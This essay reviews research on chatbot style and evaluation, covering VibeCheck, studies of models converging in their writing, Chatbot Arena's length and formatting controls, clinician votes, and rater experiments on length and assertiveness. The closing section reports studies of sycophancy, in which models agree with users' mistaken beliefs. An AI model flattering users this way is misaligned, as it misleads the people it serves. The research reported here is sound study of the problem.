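Researchers can only count features they have already thought of. VibeCheck, a system by Dunlap and colleagues, uses a language model to look for distinguishing features. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts, each with one answer from model A and one from model B. It proposes axes on which the answers differ and describes the low and high end of each. The system then keeps the axes that come up most often.

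Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, judge a larger set of answers, in pairs, on each axis. A pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are level or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge scores every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a score that changes with the order counts as 0. The system averages the two judges' scores, rounding 0.5 to 1 and −0.5 to −1.

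VibeCheck then tests the axes in three ways:

- **Agreement.** It compares the two judges' scores using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and drops axes below 0.2.
- **Separation.** It averages the scores over all pairs to see whether one model is consistently higher, and drops axes below 0.05.
- **Preference.** It fits a formula that gives each axis a weight and adds up the weighted scores to predict which answer people preferred.

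A second, similar formula predicts which model wrote which answer. VibeCheck then looks for new axes that might explain the pairs where this formula fails. Most of the experiments used three rounds of this.

The main experiment used votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. One of the axes was typographic emphasis, which runs from plain text to frequent bold or italics. For example, if Llama puts its key terms in bold, GPT-4 does not, and both judges place Llama's answer higher whichever order the answers are shown in, the pair scores 1. If Llama is higher in 50 of 100 pairs, lower in 20 and tied in 30, the separation score is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3.

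Those counts are invented, but Llama did use more emphasis in the real data. The judges' kappa for the axis was 0.64, the highest of the ten leading axes. The axis had a positive weight in the preference formula, so voters tended to choose answers with more emphasis, though this is only a correlation.

The other axes describe Llama as friendlier and funnier than the other two models, with more examples and formatting and fewer comments on ethics. Llama also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. The judges agreed least about personal pronouns, with a kappa of 0.32, although a simple program could count them exactly. AI judges are more useful for features that are hard to count, such as humour.

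Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on three other tasks, for which AI judges supplied the preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which VibeCheck's axes correctly predicted the source of each answer and the preferred answer.

| Models and task | Source | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, user chats | 80 | 61 |
| Command X against TNLG v2, news summaries | 71 | 61 |
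| GPT-4o against Llama 3 405B, maths | 97 | 73 |
| GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash, image captions | 99 | 89 |

The axes are clearly better at identifying models than at explaining preferences. In the chat comparison, a generic list of ten axes predicted users' preferences as well as the axes found by searching the actual answers for differences (both 61%), but it identified the model only 72% of the time.

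The preference scores for summaries and maths are also less impressive given that AI judges preferred Command X's summary 71% of the time and GPT-4o's solution 76% of the time. Always picking the more popular model would have predicted the judges' preferences about as well as the axes did, or better.

Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck against an earlier study in which 200 people had described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The system found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. It can also return different axes each time it runs. It is a good way to find candidate traits, but a single run doesn't give a complete or stable description.

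### Evidence that models write alike

Other researchers have found that different models give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

One study turned each response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compared the embeddings using cosine similarity. This is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Responses by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses by different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases, including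 "Elevate your iPhone with our".

It is hard to tell whether a similarity of 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of random responses, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but those responses mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the convergence.

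Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so the narrow range of ideas may only reflect human habits. Testing this requires human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few through crowdsourcing but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

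*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with answers that volunteers had written for a chatbot training dataset. It used 390 prompts from the dataset, in 13 languages. Answers by different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for different models and 0.857 for repeated answers by one model. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque.

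This is better evidence that models converge more than people do, but there were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were about four times as long. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, repeated answers by one model were still much more alike than answers by different people. They did not report the same check for answers by different models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites further evidence from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after they allowed for differences in structure.

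### How a shared style leaves room for differences

Two models can make similar points in answers that look quite different. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, describe two responses with an embedding similarity of 0.852. Human readers rated the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning but only 1 for similarity of form. Across 90 pairs, embedding similarity had no significant correlation with readers' judgements of form.

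Qiu and colleagues therefore compared 18 models on 25 separate features, using 279 open-ended prompts and at least 30 responses per model to each. For each feature they calculated three average distances: between responses by the same model to the same prompt, between responses by different models to the same prompt, and between random responses to any prompts. They combined these into a score:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

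A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than two responses by the same model do, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random responses. For the use of headings, the distances were 0.507 for random responses, 0.404 between models and 0.080 within a model, so the score is (0.507 − 0.404) / (0.507 − 0.080), or about 0.24. Each model is consistent in whether it uses headings, but models differ a lot from one another. The table shows scores for some other features.

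| Feature | Score (N) |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | 0.905 |
| Information, matched sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.715 |
| Response length | 0.433 |
| Exact overlap in wording | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.101 |

The models mostly say similar things but begin, arrange and end their answers in their own ways. This fits the classifier experiments, where a response's first word was often a strong clue to its source. It also helps to explain another result from Jiang and colleagues, who picked out the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. They took this as a sign of convergence, since all 50 would come from one model if the models were completely distinct. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues,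 50 random responses would come from about 22 models, so which model wrote a response still made a considerable difference.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Different models' answers became closer in overall meaning, which agrees with an earlier study by Patel and colleagues. However, the distance between models changed significantly on 21 features, and it grew on 14 of them. Each model's own answers became more consistent on 17 of 22 features. The comparison over time covers only five families of open-weight models, so its results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

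Models can also change together without becoming more alike. On Rudnicka and Juzek's map, nearly all of the 2026 models are to one side of the 2024 models. If every model had moved the same distance in the same direction, the gaps between them would not have changed.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that two main features, entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and variety of vocabulary, separated AI text from human text across eight models and five types of writing. The other features depended heavily on the model and the type of writing.

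Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had models continue human-written passages and compared the results with the human continuations. They measured each difference against the normal variation between neighbouring passages of human text. Every model departed from human style in its own way, so *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) concludes that there is no single "AI language". Many earlier claims about such a language may instead describe ChatGPT, since only 15 of the 44 studies in a survey that Rudnicka and Juzek cite used more than one family of models.

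Qiu and colleagues examined when these differences arise by following two post-training processes stage by stage. Each model developed its own habits while learning to imitate example answers. Preference training then strengthened some of the differences between models and weakened others.

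## Leaderboard votes and the effect of style on which answer wins

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. Arena then shows the models' names, and according to Contrary Research, any later votes don't count towards the ranking. Arena also discards conversations in which the user tries to identify a model, for example by asking its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* puts these at under 4% of votes. But this filter can't catch voters who recognise a model by its manner.

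### How votes become scores

A simple win percentage would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 0.4 gives the stronger one a chance of about 60%. We can't observe the strengths directly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is called logistic regression.

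In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of another 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. Odds multiply under this formula, so A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This only works if one number can describe a model against every opponent and on every prompt, which is a strong assumption.

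Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A's lead over B would be about 70 points. Each score has a margin of error because the number of votes is limited. LMArena, now called Arena, has always reported these margins and the ties they imply, so several models can share second place.

### Adding a term for length

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the leaderboard, added style to the formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

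P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is the weight of that difference. The computer estimates g and the strengths together from the votes. The full version has four such terms, for length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists.

Votes can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same two models meet many times, and the gap in length between their answers varies between meetings. Their strengths stay fixed, so if A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, only the length term can account for it. The regression then applies the same weight, g, to the models' usual lengths. A model that always writes more than its rivals loses the part of its lead that the regression attributes to length.

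LMSYS had to choose how to measure the gap. A difference of 20 tokens is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. So LMSYS divided the difference by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The first pair gives 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02, and the second gives 20 / 60, or about 0.33. An answer twice as long as the other always scores a third. Many answers have no headers, and the formula as printed gives a score of 1 whenever only one answer in a pair has them, whether it has one header or ten.

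LMSYS then "normalizes" this ratio but doesn't define the step. Normalizing usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If LMSYS did this, one unit is roughly the size of a typical length gap between two answers on Arena. One unit can't be a raw ratio of 1, because one of the answers would have to be empty. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, one unit would mean that one answer was almost twice as long as the other.

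*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, the April 2025 update of the method, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length. For two equally strong models, a − b is zero, so an answer one unit longer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.238), or about 56%. An answer two units longer wins about 62% of the time. One unit is equivalent to about 41 Elo points.

If A typically writes one unit more than B and beats it 62% of the time, the same arithmetic takes 0.238 off A's lead in log-odds, leaving an expected win rate of 56% at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) also estimates win rates at equal length, using choices made by a language model.

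### Length, lists and the rankings of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the formula with length alone, with formatting alone and with both. The table gives the coefficients, along with those from April 2025, when the formula also included tone and emojis.

| Feature | Length only, 2024 | Formatting only, 2024 | Both, 2024 | With tone and emojis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
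| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

When the regression includes both length and formatting, the coefficient for length is more than three times the sum of the coefficients for the formatting features. Adding length lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Longer answers presumably contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length. Adding the formatting features hardly changes the coefficient for length.

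The adjustment changed the ranking more than a 56% win rate might suggest. Five models that shared sixth place in LMSYS's overall table before the adjustment ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. The next table shows those five and two others.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
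| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS began by asking why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Adjusting for style lowered GPT-4o mini and raised Claude, as puzzled users had expected. The shift was bigger on hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it rose only one place on hard prompts and didn't move overall. ChatGPT-4o was first in every version of the table, so style doesn't explain its first place.

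Formatting had smaller coefficients than length, so it matters less in a typical vote, but controlling for it changed some models' ranks more. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone. A model's adjustment depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its rivals'. Claude 3 Opus probably used much less markup than its competitors without writing much less text.

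### Tone and emojis

For the 2025 update, Chen and colleagues counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation, from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so that a calm answer about a funeral would count as neutral.

The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive one, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. These are all small compared with the coefficient for length. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, practically zero, so emojis don't seem to have won votes by themselves. Controlling for all these features lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7.

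The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these percentages don't account for the length of the answers or which models wrote them. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, they would have won many of those votes anyway. Some answers that Gemini labelled negative may also have been refusals, which voters may have rejected for reasons other than tone.

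Surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that these answers come from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. Preferring a harsh tone in those conversations is hardly a bias, because the user asked for it.

### A second leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar analysis on a different group of users. Scale sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in people taking its leaderboard seriously. Users chat with a model they choose in Scale's app. The app occasionally offers a comparison between that model and another, with both names hidden, and the user can prefer either answer or call both good or both bad. About 60% of users have judged three comparisons or fewer, and 89% have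 been to college.

In Scale's data, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The remaining votes are presumably ties. These figures aren't comparable with Arena's 56%. A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, and Scale's percentages are raw, so they include any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that don't.

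Scale then added style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as LMSYS had. It used the raw difference in token counts, so 500 tokens against 520 counts the same as 20 against 40. It also added a term for each answer's loading time. Longer answers, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, slower loading were all associated with more wins. Scale suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

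Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Google's models wrote the longest answers. With all the controls, GPT-5 Chat came first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. The top two were 19 Elo points apart, and only about 120 points separated the first of the 13 entries from the last. If gaps on Arena are similar, the 41 points for one unit of length are enough to reorder much of a leaderboard.

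OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that Scale used often returned text without markdown, and Scale passed it on unchanged instead of asking for formatting. Their low ranks may therefore be partly due to how Scale connected to them. Someone using the same model in another app might see a better-formatted answer.

### What the adjustment can take away

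LMSYS hoped that the adjusted scores would come closer to each model's "intrinsic ability". They do so only if voters reward length for its own sake, and LMSYS warned that longer answers may win because they are better.

Style control can remove an entire advantage that voters had good reason to reward. In an extreme hypothetical case, voters care nothing about length but like to see the working in a maths answer. They choose an answer with working over one without it 70% of the time, and toss a coin when both answers or neither include it. The working makes an answer one unit longer. Most models include it sometimes, so across their votes the longer answer wins 70% of the time when lengths differ, and the coefficient for length is 0.85. A model that always shows its working beats one that never does 70% of the time, which is a lead of 0.85 in strength. Style control subtracts 0.85 for length,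 which leaves the two models with equal ratings.

Nothing in Arena's data says how close the real case is to this one.

Scale's control for loading time has the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.1 has a "thinking" version that works through a problem before it answers, and this version fell from second to seventh when Scale controlled for loading time alone. If the extra time improved its answers, the control would have penalised that improvement. The improvement may have been small, because when Scale directly compared thinking and ordinary versions of Claude, it found that thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts, which were uncommon.

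The adjustment can also remove too little. It only covers the features on its list, so a model that won votes through humour in 2024 kept all of them. It also applies one average weight to every conversation. Users who want a tutorial and users who want a one-line answer may have opposite tastes, so a coefficient of 0.238 may not describe either group.

LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Whether the adjusted or unadjusted ranking is more useful depends on its purpose. Someone who will read a chatbot's answers as they come may want the unadjusted ranking, since length and layout are part of what they get. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who plans to limit the length and strip out the formatting, but it only estimates how those shorter answers would fare, since nobody has voted on them.

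### Doctors' votes and doctors' ratings

Longer answers may win votes because they are better, so a separate rating of quality would help isolate the effect of length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) includes such ratings for answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 models. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or below means a clinically meaningful failure.

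Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, and at first sight their table of models supports this. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0%. Llama 3.3 70B, second to last in preference, had a rate of 6.8%.

The pattern across all the models is less clear. Elhassan and colleagues chart preference rank against harmlessness failures and report a correlation of −0.61, which they interpret as a misalignment between preference and safety. But the preference scores and failure rates they print for 12 models show almost no correlation (about −0.06). When they split the data by answer length, preference for short answers correlated with better ratings for accuracy (0.62) and harmlessness (0.25). For long answers, the correlations were 0.01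 and −0.14. Only the last figure suggests a negative relationship between preference and harmlessness, and it is weak for so few models. The models also answered different sets of questions, some of which involved reading heart traces, so the comparison between them isn't fair.

Individual votes are better evidence because both answers respond to the same question. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician chose between the two answers and rated both.

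| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39% to 46% of votes, the clinician did not rate the chosen answer as better on a given criterion (the sum of the last two columns), but most of those are ties. When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful, they voted for it 93% of the time, and when they rated one as more accurate, they voted for it 97% of the time. So at the level of individual votes, preference and safety ratings agree quite strongly. This agreement may be inflated, since a clinician who has already picked a favourite might rate it generously.

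Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different sets of features predicted the votes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. A "surface" set, made up of length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. The researchers take this as evidence that presentation slightly outweighs safety. But completeness is more than presentation in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous. The two sets also overlap heavily, since their scores add up to far more than 0.731, and the analysis doesn't show how much of the surface score comes from length alone.

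Clinicians gave long answers failing marks for accuracy 50% of the time, compared with 24% for short answers, and the failure rates for harmlessness were almost the same as those for accuracy. Length may not have caused the failures, because hard cases probably call for long answers and also produce more mistakes. Failures also rose with the length of the question. The harmlessness rates are hard to reconcile with the table of models, in which no model fails on harmlessness more than 18% of the time.

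What worries me least in these data is a clinician knowingly choosing the more dangerous answer, which was rare.

The larger risk comes from the many votes where the ratings were tied. Something other than safety decided those votes, and it could easily have been length or clarity.

### Arena's method since 2025

Style control is still part of Arena's method. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, and LMArena's public ranking code includes the same extension. But Arena doesn't apply it everywhere. In August 2025 it removed style control from its leaderboard for chatbots with web search because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, which is direct evidence that a single style coefficient doesn't carry over from one kind of task to another.

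In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It had been doing this with 10% of such chats, and it found two new biases in the results. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

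The correction for position is better justified than the one for length. As long as chance decides which model appears on the left, the left-hand answers are no better on average, so any advantage they have must come from their position. The company effect is more ambiguous. Users may have grown used to one developer's style during the conversation, or a model may perform better when it continues from the answers of another model by the same developer.

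The effect of length could be established as firmly if length were also assigned at random. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials on length and markdown. Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 includes no such trial and no style coefficients newer than those of April 2025. However, the changelog mainly lists new models and scoring changes, so a trial could have taken place without appearing in it.

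## Experiments with human raters on style and correctness

Unlike leaderboard votes, experiments let researchers plant errors in an answer or change its tone, then record what people prefer or believe. In several such experiments, people trusted or preferred flawed answers that were long or sounded confident.

This could happen for three reasons. Raters may miss the errors, notice them but care more about style, or find checking too much effort and judge accuracy by style instead. Raters who miss errors need more knowledge or better sources, and those who notice them but prefer style need different instructions. Those who skip checking need it to be easier or better paid.

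### Planted errors and short answers

Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that need no special knowledge, had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each, and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type was written at about 100 words and at about 50. A correct answer about coping with stress recommended exercise and sleep, while one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

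In the United States, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between these answers, with ties allowed. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics. The table gives Elo ratings for some of the answers. All ratings started at 1000.

| Answer | Words | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
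| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors | 100 | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers preferred a longer answer with several major errors to a short correct one by 55 points, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time if a tie counts as half a win. The experts preferred the short correct answer by 137 points, or about 69%. Wu and Aji also say that judges favoured factual errors over bad grammar, but the crowd workers did so by only 10 points, and the experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical answer.

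Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by a similar amount with both groups, 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Several major errors lowered the score of a 100-word answer by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. The groups therefore differed mainly in their reaction to errors in these comparisons. Their preference for the longer correct answer is not necessarily a bias, since 50 words leave less room for useful advice.

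Wu and Aji then had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, while the experts gave them 1040 and 787. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors and simply cared more about style, their accuracy ratings should have shown a larger gap. Their accuracy ratings did depend on length, with correct answers of 100 words getting 1056 points, 93 more than correct answers half as long.

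The crowd workers may have taken length as a sign of accuracy, or they may hardly have read the answers, since "Floga" is an easy error to notice. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while the experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The extra time could explain as much of the experts' advantage as their education does. The experts' ratings are also less certain, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

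### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) changed the tone of answers by adding a hidden instruction to each prompt. One instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, another told it to be cautious and uncertain, and others asked for simple or complex language. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Five models, all now old, wrote the answers: Command 6B and 52B, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Llama 2 13B.

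One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked their errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers that the workers and the researchers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
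| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the workers found the fewest in them. The workers reported errors in these answers about a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with a fifth as often for ordinary answers and more than half as often for cautious ones. Complex language had no such effect, since the workers reported errors in 4% to 5% of answers whether the language was simple or complex.

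These ratios are rough. A sample of 300 answers gives only about 60 for each of the five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on between 6 and 15 errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The workers' figures probably understate what individual workers noticed, because Hosking and colleagues used the most common of several workers' marks for each answer, so an error that only one worker spotted would usually not be counted.

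The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay left little time for it. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate above £13 an hour, so they typically had less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error and give an overall score. Many may well have judged some facts by how the answer sounded.

In an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, with 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score the most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Different people marked the errors and scored the quality, so the scorers may never have noticed the errors. When annotators looked for errors before scoring quality, their scores followed the errors more closely. This suggests that factual errors got little weight partly because scorers overlooked them, and that asking annotators to check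 an answer before they score it would make its errors count for more.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with quality scores, at 0.68, but this doesn't show that people like an assertive tone for its own sake. Better answers may sound surer, and the instruction to be cautious changed more than the tone, raising refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers. One cautious model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead, so a low score for its answer would have little to do with style.

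### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people believed an answer rather than how much they liked it. Each of the 301 participants, recruited in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

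In the main experiment on style, 179 of the participants saw explanations at three lengths and three levels of stated certainty. The shortest were about nine words long, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

Participants were more confident in the longer explanations. The evidence is fairly strong, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations against short ones, and over 100 for short ones against a bare statement. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if the difference is real as if it is not. It does not measure the size of the difference.

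Longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a person was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random incorrect one, which would be 50% of the time for someone guessing. The result was 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare statements, and the data favoured no real difference between the two. The same measure gave 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

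The most likely reason here is that people couldn't detect the errors. The exam questions were hard, and most participants had no training in the subjects. When they had to answer the questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Stated certainty strongly affected participants' confidence, even though the experiment assigned it regardless of how likely the model was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the cases where the stated certainty happened to match the model's own probability. In those cases, participants' confidence was a better guide to whether the answer was correct. This only simulates a chatbot that hedges accurately, since nobody in the experiment used one, but it suggests that people can make good use of stated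 certainty when it is informative.

### When style is a sensible shortcut

Suppose that 80% of confident answers and 60% of hesitant ones are right, and that checking a pair takes ten minutes. A worker paid £0.60 for the pair will do better than chance by choosing the confident answer without checking either one. This is a reasonable way to judge as long as confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

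In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, confidence stopped being a sign of correctness because hidden instructions set the tone of the answers. The researchers found no factual errors in 75% of the assertive answers, compared with 87% of the cautious ones. The workers had no way of knowing that the assertive answers were more likely to contain errors. Whether this is also true in ordinary use depends on how a chatbot's developer has trained it to express certainty.

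In the experiments by Wu and Aji and by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers left errors unmarked even when they had to judge accuracy directly. This is good evidence that they don't simply see errors and ignore them, but it doesn't show whether they were unable to find the errors or unwilling to spend the time. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change only how easy or rewarding it is to check, for example by giving half the raters the correct facts or paying them for each error they find. Wu and Aji's comparison of experts with crowd workers can't separate them, because the experts had both more education and more time.

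People who know the subject seem to give accuracy a lot of weight. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study nearly always voted for the answer they had rated more accurate. The evidence from programming is less clear. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. But people mostly didn't prefer ChatGPT's answers, and the two percentages don't show how many of the preferred answers were wrong.

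### Answers that match the user's view

A wrong answer can also be attractive because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences that Anthropic has used in training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these comparisons to fit a formula that predicts which answer people preferred.

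The formula correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

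This analysis uses existing choices, so it has the same weakness as the leaderboard regressions. Users are often right, and an answer that agrees with a correct user is usually better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addresses this by considering whether the user's claim was valid. In data from Chatbot Arena, hh-rlhf and a third collection called Community Alignment, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the two answers were often equally validating. The preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Its size also varied between datasets, so training on human preference data does not always teach models to flatter users.

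Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a version of Claude 1.3 write two answers to each, one explaining why it was mistaken and one agreeing with it. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to choose the best. Five crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, judged each pair.

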